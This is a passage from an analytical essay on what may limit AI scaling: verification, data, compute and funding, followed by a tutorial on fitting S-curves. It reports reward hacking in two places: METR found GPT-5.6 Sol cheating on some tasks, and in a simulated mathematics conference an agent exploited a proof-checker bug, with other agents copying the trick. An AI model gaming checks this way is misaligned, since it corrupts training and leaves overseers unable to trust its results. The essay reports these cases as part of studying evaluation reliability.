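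Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines it as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. Under that definition, no training could add an ability, because a language model can in principle write any sequence of tokens and would eventually write every answer. A more useful test is whether training lets the model solve a problem at a cost somebody would pay. If training raises the success rate from one in a million to one in ten, a customer has gained something new, even if the base model could have produced the answer by luck.

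The number of attempts also matters less when nobody can check the answers, because a customer with one right answer among 256 still has to find it. If a reliable verifier is available, RLVR saves the customer the cost of the extra attempts. Without one, the customer has to rely on the first answer, so raising its success rate may determine whether the model is useful.

Developers have a reason to preserve rare solutions, because the next round of training can build on them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating preservation as a separate goal from making common solutions reliable or discovering new ones. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

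On balance, current RLVR mostly makes existing abilities reliable, and adds new ones when training is long, concentrates on hard problems, or includes a teacher. If that also holds at the frontier, returns to RLVR should fall as a model uses up what it learned in pretraining. That would be one explanation for Ord's low estimate of those returns. But none of these experiments used a frontier model, and most of the trained models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

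### Whether the gains carry over

Developers wouldn't need to check answers on every kind of task if training on checkable tasks improved models at all of them. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that in controlled experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several non-mathematical abilities more reliably than training on worked solutions did. It also warns that this doesn't mean reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produces general reasoning in every setting.

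That is encouraging but limited evidence. Keeping an ability while improving at mathematics shows only that training did not damage it, not that the model would get better at law or management. NVIDIA's broad gains don't settle whether improvement carries over to untrained tasks either, because NVIDIA trained its model on every kind of task for which it reported those gains.

Transfer is also hard to measure, because researchers can only measure improvement on tasks they can judge. They can still test work that is too expensive to check during training. A panel of lawyers could grade 200 of a model's contracts before and after it practises mathematics, even if the panel couldn't grade the thousands of answers in each training step. This could show whether skills like planning and noticing one's own mistakes carry over to legal work. Knowledge of what a particular client will accept seems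 much less likely to come from practising mathematics.

### Widening what can be checked

Developers can also try to make more work checkable by using rubrics, which break a vague judgement into specific questions. For a medical summary, these might be whether it mentions the patient's allergies, gives the right dose and avoids unsupported claims. A language model can then answer each question separately. This reduces disagreement about what a good answer is, but the grading model can still make mistakes, and the rubric may leave out what matters most. Training a model against the rubric doesn't reward it for doing well on anything the rubric omits.

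A model judge without a rubric is more flexible but easier to fool. NVIDIA's researchers chose programmatic checks partly because learned judges often reward answers merely for being polite or long. A judge will also reward any misconceptions it shares with the model. According to the survey, the closer the judge is to the model it trains, the more the measured gains depend on the base model and on exploitable patterns in the judge's decisions.

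Formal proof solves the accuracy problem for part of mathematics. A mathematician or model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Stroebl and colleagues call proof checkers oracles because a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. This makes f zero in the formula, so even a model that succeeds once in a million attempts can be useful if each attempt takes little enough compute.

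A proof checker's guarantee covers only the statement in the proof language. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the original mathematical claim, and that the claim is interesting. Much mathematics also remains outside these systems. The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 were only partly formalised. A proof checker can check the formal part, but mathematicians have to read the rest, and models can write such papers much faster than people can review them.

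Simulated environments extend checking to longer tasks. A developer could build a copy of an online shop and check whether an agent ordered the right item, however it did so. The developer can reset the shop after each attempt, as Karpathy's rule requires. But an agent trained in the copy may fail in a real shop with missing stock or a redesigned page. In a simulated company, the developer also has to program how customers respond to decisions, and if those responses are wrong, the reward is wrong too.

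RLVR is confined to tasks that a program can check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes learning to reason without a verifier, from examples of good work by experts. Progress would then be limited by the supply of examples, so the method may suit fields like law, where experts have left many finished documents, better than fields where good work is rare or secret.

### When the measurements fail too

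A faulty check can also distort measurements of a finished model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks, and the estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
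| counts as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures is METR's standard method, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. A trend extended through this model can show either faster progress or a slowdown, depending on which estimate is used.

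The tests in SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark behind some of the price estimates in the section on longer reasoning, have the opposite fault of rejecting correct solutions. Human reviewers had already screened the benchmark's 500 problems, which come from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

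They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required code details that the task had not specified, so they rejected working programs. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task had not requested.

These faults may have made progress appear to slow. OpenAI noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent. The leading models were therefore close to the highest score a model could be expected to reach honestly, and their scores would have flattened even if they kept getting better at programming.

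OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. This raises scores, whereas unfair tests lower them, because a model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the exact code the test requires. The two errors don't reliably cancel out, and a model that scored well above 84 percent might have remembered more answers rather than been more skilled. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks scores on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

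### Whether verification is the deepest limit

Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that several supposed limits on AI are really shortages of verification. In their view, developers are running out of independent confirmation that text is true, rather than text itself, which models can write in any quantity. A model that tries to improve itself also has to test each change, and if the tests involve the physical world, their speed limits how fast it can improve. More compute speeds up learning from verified information but doesn't supply that information.

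Checking also becomes more important as tasks get longer. If a task has k steps and an agent completes each with probability d, it completes the whole task with probability d^k, assuming that steps fail independently and the agent never retries. For a six-step task, that is 53 percent if each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, and 26 percent if each succeeds 80 percent of the time. Allowing one retry per step raises the 53 percent to 94 percent, but the agent then needs a verifier at every step to detect failures.

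Ding and Wang conclude that developers should train agents in real commercial systems, where it is clear whether a payment cleared or a delivery arrived. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such systems, so their employer would benefit if developers agreed. They propose experiments that could prove them wrong, but they published their conclusion before those experiments were done. A cleared payment is also a poor guide to whether the customer should have bought the product.

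The opposing argument is that verification will improve along with the models. A better model can find more errors in a proof, write more thorough tests and spend more compute on each check. Even a verifier that stays the same becomes more useful as the model it trains improves. With f at 5 percent, raising the model's success rate from 1 to 10 percent raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 17 to 69 percent. Training on those answers then improves the model further.

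Training against a verifier works only if the model learns to be right rather than to fool the verifier. Finding an error in an honest attempt is often easier than making the attempt. Finding errors is harder when training has selected answers because they passed, since the verifier must then catch every kind of wrong answer that millions of attempts might find to get past it. Using a stronger model as the judge helps, but no stronger model is available to judge the most advanced one.

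Developers also keep moving to harder tasks, where the success rate starts low again. If each new generation of tasks starts with a success rate ten times lower than the last, judges have to accept wrong answers about a tenth as often to keep accepted answers equally reliable. Developers can handle verification with compute if judges improve that fast, but if judges improve more slowly, a growing share of the answers that reinforcement learning rewards will be wrong as tasks get harder.

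Some answers can be checked only by waiting for results, however good a model's judgement is. A model might predict from experience whether a drug will help patients, and developers could train on such predictions, but someone still has to run the trial to find out whether they were right.

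## Which limit would bind first

Compute, text and checking could each run short in a different year. If all three are necessary, the scarcest one limits how fast models can scale, as the idea of a single binding constraint assumes. If they are substitutes, a developer can make up for a shortage of one by using more of another.

Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, its useful data 1.5-fold and its capacity to check answers twofold. If these inputs form a chain, useful training grows only as fast as the slowest of them, data, which grows 3.4-fold in three years. If they are substitutes that count equally, useful training grows with the cube root of their product, so it grows 12-fold in the same three years.

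| | Growth in three years, chain | Growth in three years, substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rates as above | 3.4× | 12× |
| Compute grows only twofold a year | 3.4× | 6× |
| Data grows threefold a year | 8× | 24× |

Slower growth in compute doesn't change the result if the inputs work like a chain, because data was already the limit, but it halves the result if they can substitute for each other. Forecasters who agree about the supply of every input can therefore disagree about whether a funding crisis would matter.

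The inputs can substitute for one another at first, but later the scarcest one increasingly limits progress. Developers can pay for expert writing and grading, and they can use compute to make up for some missing text by training on the same text repeatedly and ensembling models. But this takes more and more compute, and no amount of compute replaces the years a drug trial takes.

### What forecasters expect to run short

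Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that electricity would limit scaling first, then chips, with data and latency further off. Its ranges overlap so much that this order is uncertain. Data would bind before chips on the lowest estimates, but last of the four on the highest. The researchers expected images, video and audio to roughly triple the available data. Since the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, tripling it allows a training run with nine times the compute, so the order depends heavily on how much models learn from these. The study did not include verification as a limit because it came out before OpenAI announced o1.

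Epoch AI later added construction time as a reason to expect a slowdown. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that xAI built the cluster for Grok 3 in 122 days, but that one to two years is more typical and sites above a gigawatt often take longer. If a developer waits to see how one generation of models performs before ordering a site ten times larger, compute can grow 3.2-fold a year with a two-year wait, but only 2.2-fold with a three-year wait. Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion, one of its examples, in late 2029 or 2030. Its newer list already has Hyperion as the largest site in January 2028, so developers may be ordering sites without waiting.

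Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, named both data and compute as limits in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and considers frontier compute too expensive. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It also concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way", having found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

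Some of the benefit may not appear in anyone's revenue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier, though most of the tools were free or nearly free. This suggests developers could charge more, but they can't pay for data centres with value they don't collect. The panel did not predict that progress would stop. The 12 takeaways that Smith (2026) lists in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* include a warning that the next five years will be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

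In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and systems more capable than large organisations. Three are the limits on data, economic resources and evaluation. The others are that neural networks may prove insufficient, research may get harder, people may deliberately slow development, and models trained on human writing may be unable to form new concepts. For example, they think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity.

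They don't rank the seven limits, but they worry about some more than others. They think a data shortage might only slow progress, because compute can generate data through simulations and reinforcement learning. They say costs could become a major obstacle if progress relies entirely on scaling, and they call an evaluation crisis a serious possibility. Most of their remedies need more compute or better AI, so if compute stopped growing, developers would have less of it available to overcome the other limits.

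Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, expects several limits to arrive at almost the same time. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace of pretraining beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. He also expects natural text to run out around 2029, and suspects that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. A commenter on the post adds that with enough new text, progress would continue at the usual exponential expense rather than plateau.

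Nesov's newer forecast, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimates how two of these limits interact. He guesses that the largest model of 2026 took 1.3 × 10^27 operations to train and that one in 2028 will take 2 × 10^28, about 15 times as many. A sparser mixture-of-experts design would make that compute twice as effective, for a 30-fold gain. But the 2028 model would have 4.5 times too little text, which he thinks might reduce the gain by a third, to 20-fold, while compute is still growing quickly. The inputs for both models are guesses because developers haven't published them.

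The date when funding will level off is no more certain. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that this will happen around 2029–2031, when each leading company is using roughly 10 gigawatts and spending roughly $100 billion a year on compute. If Anthropic's spending on compute keeps quadrupling every year, it will pass $100 billion a year in 2027. That would mean either that funding levels off sooner than the comment predicted or that companies can afford more than it assumed.

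Growth in compute still looks the most likely to slow first, because the largest training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips for much longer. Training text may run short at about the same time and make any further growth in compute less useful. Difficulty with verification may already be limiting work outside mathematics and programming, but none of these forecasts includes a date for that limit.

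### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay new capabilities, as measured by METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so AC is effective compute. F is an unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute spent on experiments, and λ measures how much experiments help. A positive β means each further percentage improvement in algorithms takes more experimental compute than the last.

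If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Assuming that training and experiments keep constant shares of the budget, effective compute then speeds up and slows down with total compute. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. In this model, that happens only if Y is proportional to a fixed power of AC, which gives a simple rule:

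growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so going from fourfold to twofold a year halves the growth rate. If growth in compute fell from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of chip sales, time horizons would grow 57 percent as fast. Their doubling time would rise from seven months, as in 2019–2025, to about 12 months.

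Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. A model that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. They call this scenario mainly illustrative.

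They tested the model on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models of different sizes within a family share the same algorithms. A single slope relating time horizon to training compute explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95 percent after they corrected for models trained with an inefficient balance of parameters and text. But they inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the largest models had shorter time horizons than the fitted line predicted. When they allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven.

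The model also assumes that only compute limits algorithmic research. Including the number of human researchers as a second limit changes the result little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute cuts the growth rate of time horizons by about 45 percent rather than 50. If AI systems could replace those researchers, the number of researchers could grow much faster, and the growth of time horizons might no longer be proportional to the growth of compute.

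### What could push the limits back

Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, but estimates of how quickly they improve differ widely. Genewein and colleagues cite gains of about threefold a year in both image recognition and language. Ho and colleagues, who compared models across many benchmarks, put the gain at about sixfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold from time horizons, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

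Genewein and colleagues combine the threefold estimate with compute per dollar, which grows 1.5-fold a year, and investment, which grows 2.5-fold. Together these make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year. The choice of algorithmic estimate matters as much as whether investment keeps growing:

| Algorithmic progress | Investment grows 2.5-fold a year | Investment stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 11× | 4.5× |
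| 6-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 23× | 9× |
| 3-fold now, but slows in proportion to compute | 11× | 2.1× |

Effective compute would grow almost as fast with sixfold algorithmic gains and no new investment as it does with threefold gains and new investment. The last row follows Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that algorithmic research needs growing amounts of compute. That seems plausible, because most gains have come from many small changes, which developers have to test. If the assumption is right, a compute slowdown would also slow algorithmic progress, so algorithmic gains would offset much less of the slowdown than expected.

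Using chips more efficiently also doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of training text a model needs or make its answers easier to check. Better data and later training stages can reduce the need for text. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which comes close to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, but those results can't show whether it matches Grok 4 in general.

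The strongest potential offset is AI that does AI research. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping Moore's law going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI could do a researcher's whole job and effective compute grew tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months at the same cost. They conclude that rising research difficulty might be only a minor obstacle. AI already contributes in small ways. For instance, AlphaEvolve has found faster methods of multiplying matrices, the main calculation in neural networks, and improved the circuits of production chips.

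But researchers also need experiments. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI that give human labour about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and compute one third. On those figures, staff growth of 1.6-fold a year improves algorithms about 1.35-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall by three quarters each year, even if investment does not grow. If AI replaced the staff and its cost fell that fast, the same budget would buy four times as much labour each year as the year before. That would improve algorithms about 2.4-fold a year without any growth in experiments.

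This calculation assumes labour and experiments are substitutes. If progress requires both, the extra AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Building better chips also takes factories and physical tests, which more researchers can speed up only so much.

Automated research would also need reliable checks on its results. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. Formal proof removes wrong answers only if the software around the proof checker works. Training the next model on the accepted proofs would have rewarded cheating.

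### Limits by choice

People could also stop scaling before money, text or reliable checks run out. Genewein and colleagues think that a serious accident or public backlash could make further scaling politically impossible, but that economic and military competition would push countries to continue. Restrictions can also tighten the economic limit by leaving developers fewer sites, even if they have the money and chips to build. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

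### How to recognise each limit

| Limit | Expected sign | Other possible cause | Visible in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | spending and training compute grow more slowly, while loss still follows the scaling law | developers choose smaller models because they are more profitable | Spending is visible and still growing, but credit has tightened. Loss is hidden. |
| Data | loss is higher than the training compute predicts | a poor training recipe | No, because leading laboratories don't publish the necessary figures. |
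| Verification | the gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks widens | developers concentrate on programming because it sells | Only in part, because few tests measure uncheckable work well. |

The economic limit is the easiest for outsiders to track, because they can look up capital expenditure, chip sales and rental prices, and see data centres being built. These figures don't yet show a general fall in spending, although November's trouble at Nvidia made borrowing harder. Outsiders also can't tell from them how a company divides its chips between pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving customers, so pretraining could slow while total spending keeps rising.

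A data shortage would be much harder to detect. Stanford HAI notes that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while estimated training compute has kept rising. Developers might have too little text for larger models, but they might also be spending compute on reinforcement learning or keeping models small to make them cheaper to run. Frontier laboratories have also stopped reporting parameter counts, so their largest models may be missing from the trend. The open developers' datasets have grown little recently, but this could equally be due to a shortage of text or a shortage of compute.

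A lab could test for a data shortage directly by fitting a scaling law to small models trained on fresh text, using it to predict the loss of its largest model, and comparing the prediction with the result. If the large model did worse than predicted, the lab could train smaller models on the same repeated or synthetic text to see whether the data was the cause. Outsiders cannot repeat this test without the training data and the losses.

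To detect a verification limit, researchers would have to test successive models on work that can be checked automatically and work that can't, with experts grading the second kind the same way each time. The AI100 panel's list of fields that AI is already transforming includes the creative industries as well as mathematics and software, so progress is not confined to work with automatic checks. But an industry can change because AI makes adequate work cheap, even if the best work isn't improving. The creative gains might also come from pretraining on human examples, which would make them weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do without a verifier.

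A verification limit could also look like an economic one. If models improved mainly at programming and mathematics, customers in other fields might stop paying for upgrades. Developers would then spend less on training even though loss still followed the scaling law. Sales figures for each field and developers' own tests of work that no program can grade would help to distinguish the two limits.

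## How an S-curve is fitted and why its ceiling is hard to find early

A forecaster can look for the effect of a limit without knowing what the limit is. If growth slows as the limit gets closer, the slowdown should show up in the record of progress, and the forecaster can fit a curve with a ceiling to that record to estimate where growth will end. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only a series of measurements, and it often describes past growth very well. Forecasting is harder, because the data that would show where the ceiling is come late in the growth.

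### The logistic curve

Suppose y people have caught a disease and each of them infects others at a constant rate r. The number of cases then grows by ry per unit of time, which is exponential growth. If the population is only K people, infections slow down as more of the people whom carriers meet have already had the disease. When a share y/K of the population has caught it, growth falls to

y' = ry(1 − y/K)

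Here y' is the growth per unit of time. The factor in brackets, called the damping term, is close to 1 at the start and reaches 0 at the ceiling, K.

To solve the equation, take the room that is left divided by the room already filled, (K − y)/y, which equals K/y − 1. Under this rule it shrinks at the constant rate r, so after time t it has fallen from K/y0 − 1 to (K/y0 − 1)e^(−rt). Rearranging gives the logistic curve:

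y = K / (1 + (K/y0 − 1)e^(−rt))

The three parameters of a logistic S-curve are the starting value y0, the initial growth rate r and the ceiling K. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y = K/2. A ceiling ten times as high delays that point by only about 3.3 doubling times, because that is how long exponential growth takes to increase a value tenfold.

The logistic curve is symmetric, so getting from 10 to 50 percent of the ceiling takes as long as getting from 50 to 90 percent. Real growth has no obligation to behave like this, and other S-curves make different assumptions:

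| Curve | Growth per unit of time | Inflection point | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ry(1 − y/K) | 50% of the ceiling | symmetric |
| Gompertz | by × ln(K/y) | 37% of the ceiling | slows down more gradually than it speeds up |
| Bass | (p + qy/K)(K − y) | somewhat below 50% | a logistic curve with its lower end cut off |
| Richards | ry(1 − (y/K)^a) | depends on a | adjustable |

The Gompertz curve's percentage growth falls from the start, and the curve approaches its ceiling slowly. It takes 2.7 times as long to rise from the inflection point to 90 percent of the ceiling as from 10 percent to the inflection point. The Bass curve describes sales of a new product. Some customers buy regardless of what others do (p), so sales can start without existing users, and some imitate earlier buyers (q). The Richards curve, common in epidemiology, has a fourth parameter that moves the inflection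 point.

The choice of curve affects the estimated ceiling even when the forecaster has seen growth peak. If growth peaked at y = 50, the ceiling is 100 on a logistic curve and 136 on a Gompertz curve.

### Two ceilings with the same beginning

Two logistic curves both start at 1 and initially double every period, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000.

| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
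|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

After four periods, a tenfold difference in the ceiling has produced only a 13 percent difference in the values. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the first curve's 13.9 could be measured as anything from 7 to 28, and the second curve's 15.8 as anything from 8 to 32, so the error completely hides the difference. Errors that large are not unusual in AI. The interval around METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was even wider.

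Averaging measurements reduces the error only slowly. If the typical error is a factor of two, telling the curves apart with reasonable confidence at period four would take about 120 independent measurements. At period seven, four would be enough, but by then the lower curve has passed its inflection point.

In principle, three exact measurements determine all three parameters, but a small error in one of them can greatly change the calculated ceiling. Suppose a forecaster measures the curve with the ceiling of 1,000 at the start, after two periods and after four. If the middle reading is 4.5 percent too high and the others are exact, the calculated ceiling is 100. If the middle reading is instead half a percent too low, the growth looks purely exponential, with no ceiling.

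All of this assumes that the growth is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) considers a damping term that takes effect only once y reaches half the ceiling. With that kind of damping, the two curves in the example would be identical until y reached 50, so even perfect data from before that point could not distinguish them. The forum post *why sigmoids are so hard to predict* makes the same point with five growth curves that start with the same value and slope. Four level off at ceilings between 0.5 and 2, and the fifth never levels off.

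Late damping is plausible for new technologies because early adopters often differ from everyone else. If enthusiasts buy a product for its novelty and the majority wait until it is cheap, nobody can tell from early sales how many of the majority will ever buy it. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population with two such groups. Under two very different sets of assumptions about the groups, the case numbers were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

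### How the scale changes the answer

Fitting a curve means choosing the parameters that minimise its errors, usually measured as the sum of their squares. The forecaster can calculate those errors from the raw values or from their logarithms, and the two choices can give very different ceilings.

Suppose someone measures the curve with the ceiling of 1,000 once at the start and then after each of the first seven periods. The first seven readings are exact, but the last is 75 instead of 114. The forecaster then compares the data with the two curves in the example:

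| Curve | Squared error, raw values | Squared error, natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100 | 832 | 0.34 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 1,488 | 0.17 |

A ceiling of 100 fits the raw values better, while a ceiling of 1,000 fits their logarithms better. On the raw scale, the latest points affect the fit most because they are the largest. If all eight readings were off by the same percentage, the last would contribute 72 percent of the total squared error and the first almost nothing. On a logarithmic scale, each would contribute an eighth.

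Whether to fit the curve to raw values or to their logarithms depends on the errors. Raw values suit a measurement that is always off by about the same amount, and logarithms suit one that is off by about the same percentage. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, used logarithms for their epidemic data because a linear scale would have given later dates too much weight. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that the latest points also contain most of the information about the later part of the curve.

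Forecasters also have to decide whether to fit the quantity itself or its running total. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Theodore Modis tried both on Microsoft's quarterly revenue. An S-curve fitted to quarterly revenue predicts that it will level off and stay there, while one fitted to total revenue since the company's founding predicts that quarterly revenue will rise and then fall back towards zero. Both fits use the same data, and Modis chose between them by asking whether Microsoft was a passing phenomenon.

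### How large the errors are

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data to see how the error in the ceiling depends on the noise and on how much of the curve is visible. Their rule of thumb is that if at least half of the curve is visible and the error on each point is below 10 percent, the fitted ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence. Modis later quoted the same result with 95 percent confidence.

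That is respectable accuracy, but a forecaster must already know the ceiling to tell whether half of the curve is visible. The simulated data also came from logistic curves, so the 20 percent figure doesn't include the risk of choosing the wrong kind of curve.

With less of the curve, the method can fail altogether. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the mathematician John D. Cook generated noisy points from a curve with a ceiling of 1 and asked standard software to recover it:

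| Data end when the curve is at | Fitted ceiling (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 12% of its ceiling | no answer |
| 50% | no answer |
| 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Cook's test makes it hard to fit a curve to early data, because the noise was about 5 percent of the ceiling at every point, which is larger than many of the early values. However, more data did not fix the failed fits. One reader tried a different method with 10,000 points from the early part of the curve and recovered the growth rate well, but still could not determine the ceiling.

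Sandberg and colleagues explain why the ceiling is hard to find early. Data from before the inflection point are sensitive to the growth rate and barely sensitive to the ceiling, and after that point the reverse is true. Knowing the growth rate from another source should therefore help in estimating the ceiling. They tested this with five noisy points from before the inflection point, repeating the test 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages look better than they should, because the method assumed that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. That range is centered on the true value and excludes much higher ceilings, such as 5.

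Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis found that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as possible, and that noise makes this worse. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, usually one that weights recent points heavily. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later, though he pointed out that this was within the expected error.

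Sandberg and colleagues saw the same bias in a simulated epidemic. Whenever they fitted a logistic curve to data from before the real inflection point, the fit put the inflection close to the date of the forecast, and the estimated ceiling tended towards twice the current level. A distant ceiling barely affects current readings, so when the latest ones happen to be a little low, only a nearby ceiling can account for them.

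### What happened in real epidemics

Epidemics are a good test of S-curve forecasts because the numbers arrive daily and the outcome is soon known. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* fitted Richards curves early in the pandemic and put the final number of American cases at about 1.76 million. The paper warned that such early predictions are often futile. Sandberg and colleagues count it among the forecasts that were far too optimistic, along with one from July 2020 that expected 14 million infections worldwide. By the time they wrote, the real number was at least ten times as high.

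Castro and colleagues examined whether a better forecast was possible. In their model of COVID-19 in Spain, people can enter and leave confinement. Active cases peak and fall if enough people stay at home, but otherwise keep growing exponentially at a lower rate. Growth slows at first in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from the slowdown whether cases will peak or keep growing.

When fitted to data up to 29 March 2020, the model gave only a 26 percent chance that the measures in force would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak does not prove the forecast wrong. But the fit allowed for both a peak and continued exponential growth, so it was of little use to a government deciding what to do next.

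Castro and colleagues then tested whether poor data caused the uncertainty by generating perfect data from their own model. The predictions still diverged rapidly, and more data did not always narrow their range. Fits made after the real peak were better, but the date when cases would fall below 1,000 remained uncertain by about three months.

The slower exponential in this model matters beyond epidemics because someone fitting a logistic curve would mistake it for growth nearing a ceiling. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, a slowdown in compute causes time horizons to grow at a slower exponential rate in the same way.

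### When a fit works

Fits become useful once the inflection point is well past. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applied Richards curves to the second wave of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, where the turning point came on 24 May:

| Data up to | Estimated final number of cases | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 223 | 200–247 |
| 29 May | 271 | 241–302 |
| 31 May | 253 | 244–261 |
| 6 June | 249 | 247–250 |

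A day after the turning point, the range still narrowly missed the final figure. A week after it, the estimate was within 2 percent of that figure, but much of what the forecast was meant to predict had already happened.

The other good case is when the ceiling is known from outside the data. A disease can't infect more people than there are, and a product that every household buys once can't sell more units than there are households. The forecaster then doesn't have to estimate the ceiling, which is the hardest parameter to fit. In the example, suppose the forecaster knows that the ceiling is 100 and that the quantity at first doubles each period. If the reading at period four is wrong by a factor of two, the predicted inflection point moves by only a little over one period.

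Outside knowledge of when the turning point will come also helps. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, limited the possible dates of the epidemic's turning point because mosquitoes become scarce from May. Fixing the turning point near its true date brought the estimated final size close to the estimate from the full data.

However, the outside information has to be right. One COVID-19 study proposed trusting a fit once cases had passed a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues object that the study's own estimates of the ceiling were much too low, so cases would have passed a third of the estimated ceiling long before they reached a third of the real total.

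Benchmark accuracy has a known ceiling, but anyone fitting an S-curve to time horizons or the ECI has to estimate the ceiling from the data or from an argument about compute, text or verification.

### The case against the exponential

People who prefer S-curves can fairly reply that forecasting with an exponential also means assuming something about the future, and that the assumption is false in the long run. After 33 years, a product that started with one customer and doubled its customers every year would need more customers than there are people on Earth. A forecaster who leaves out the ceiling is assuming that it is too far away to matter, and should defend that assumption.

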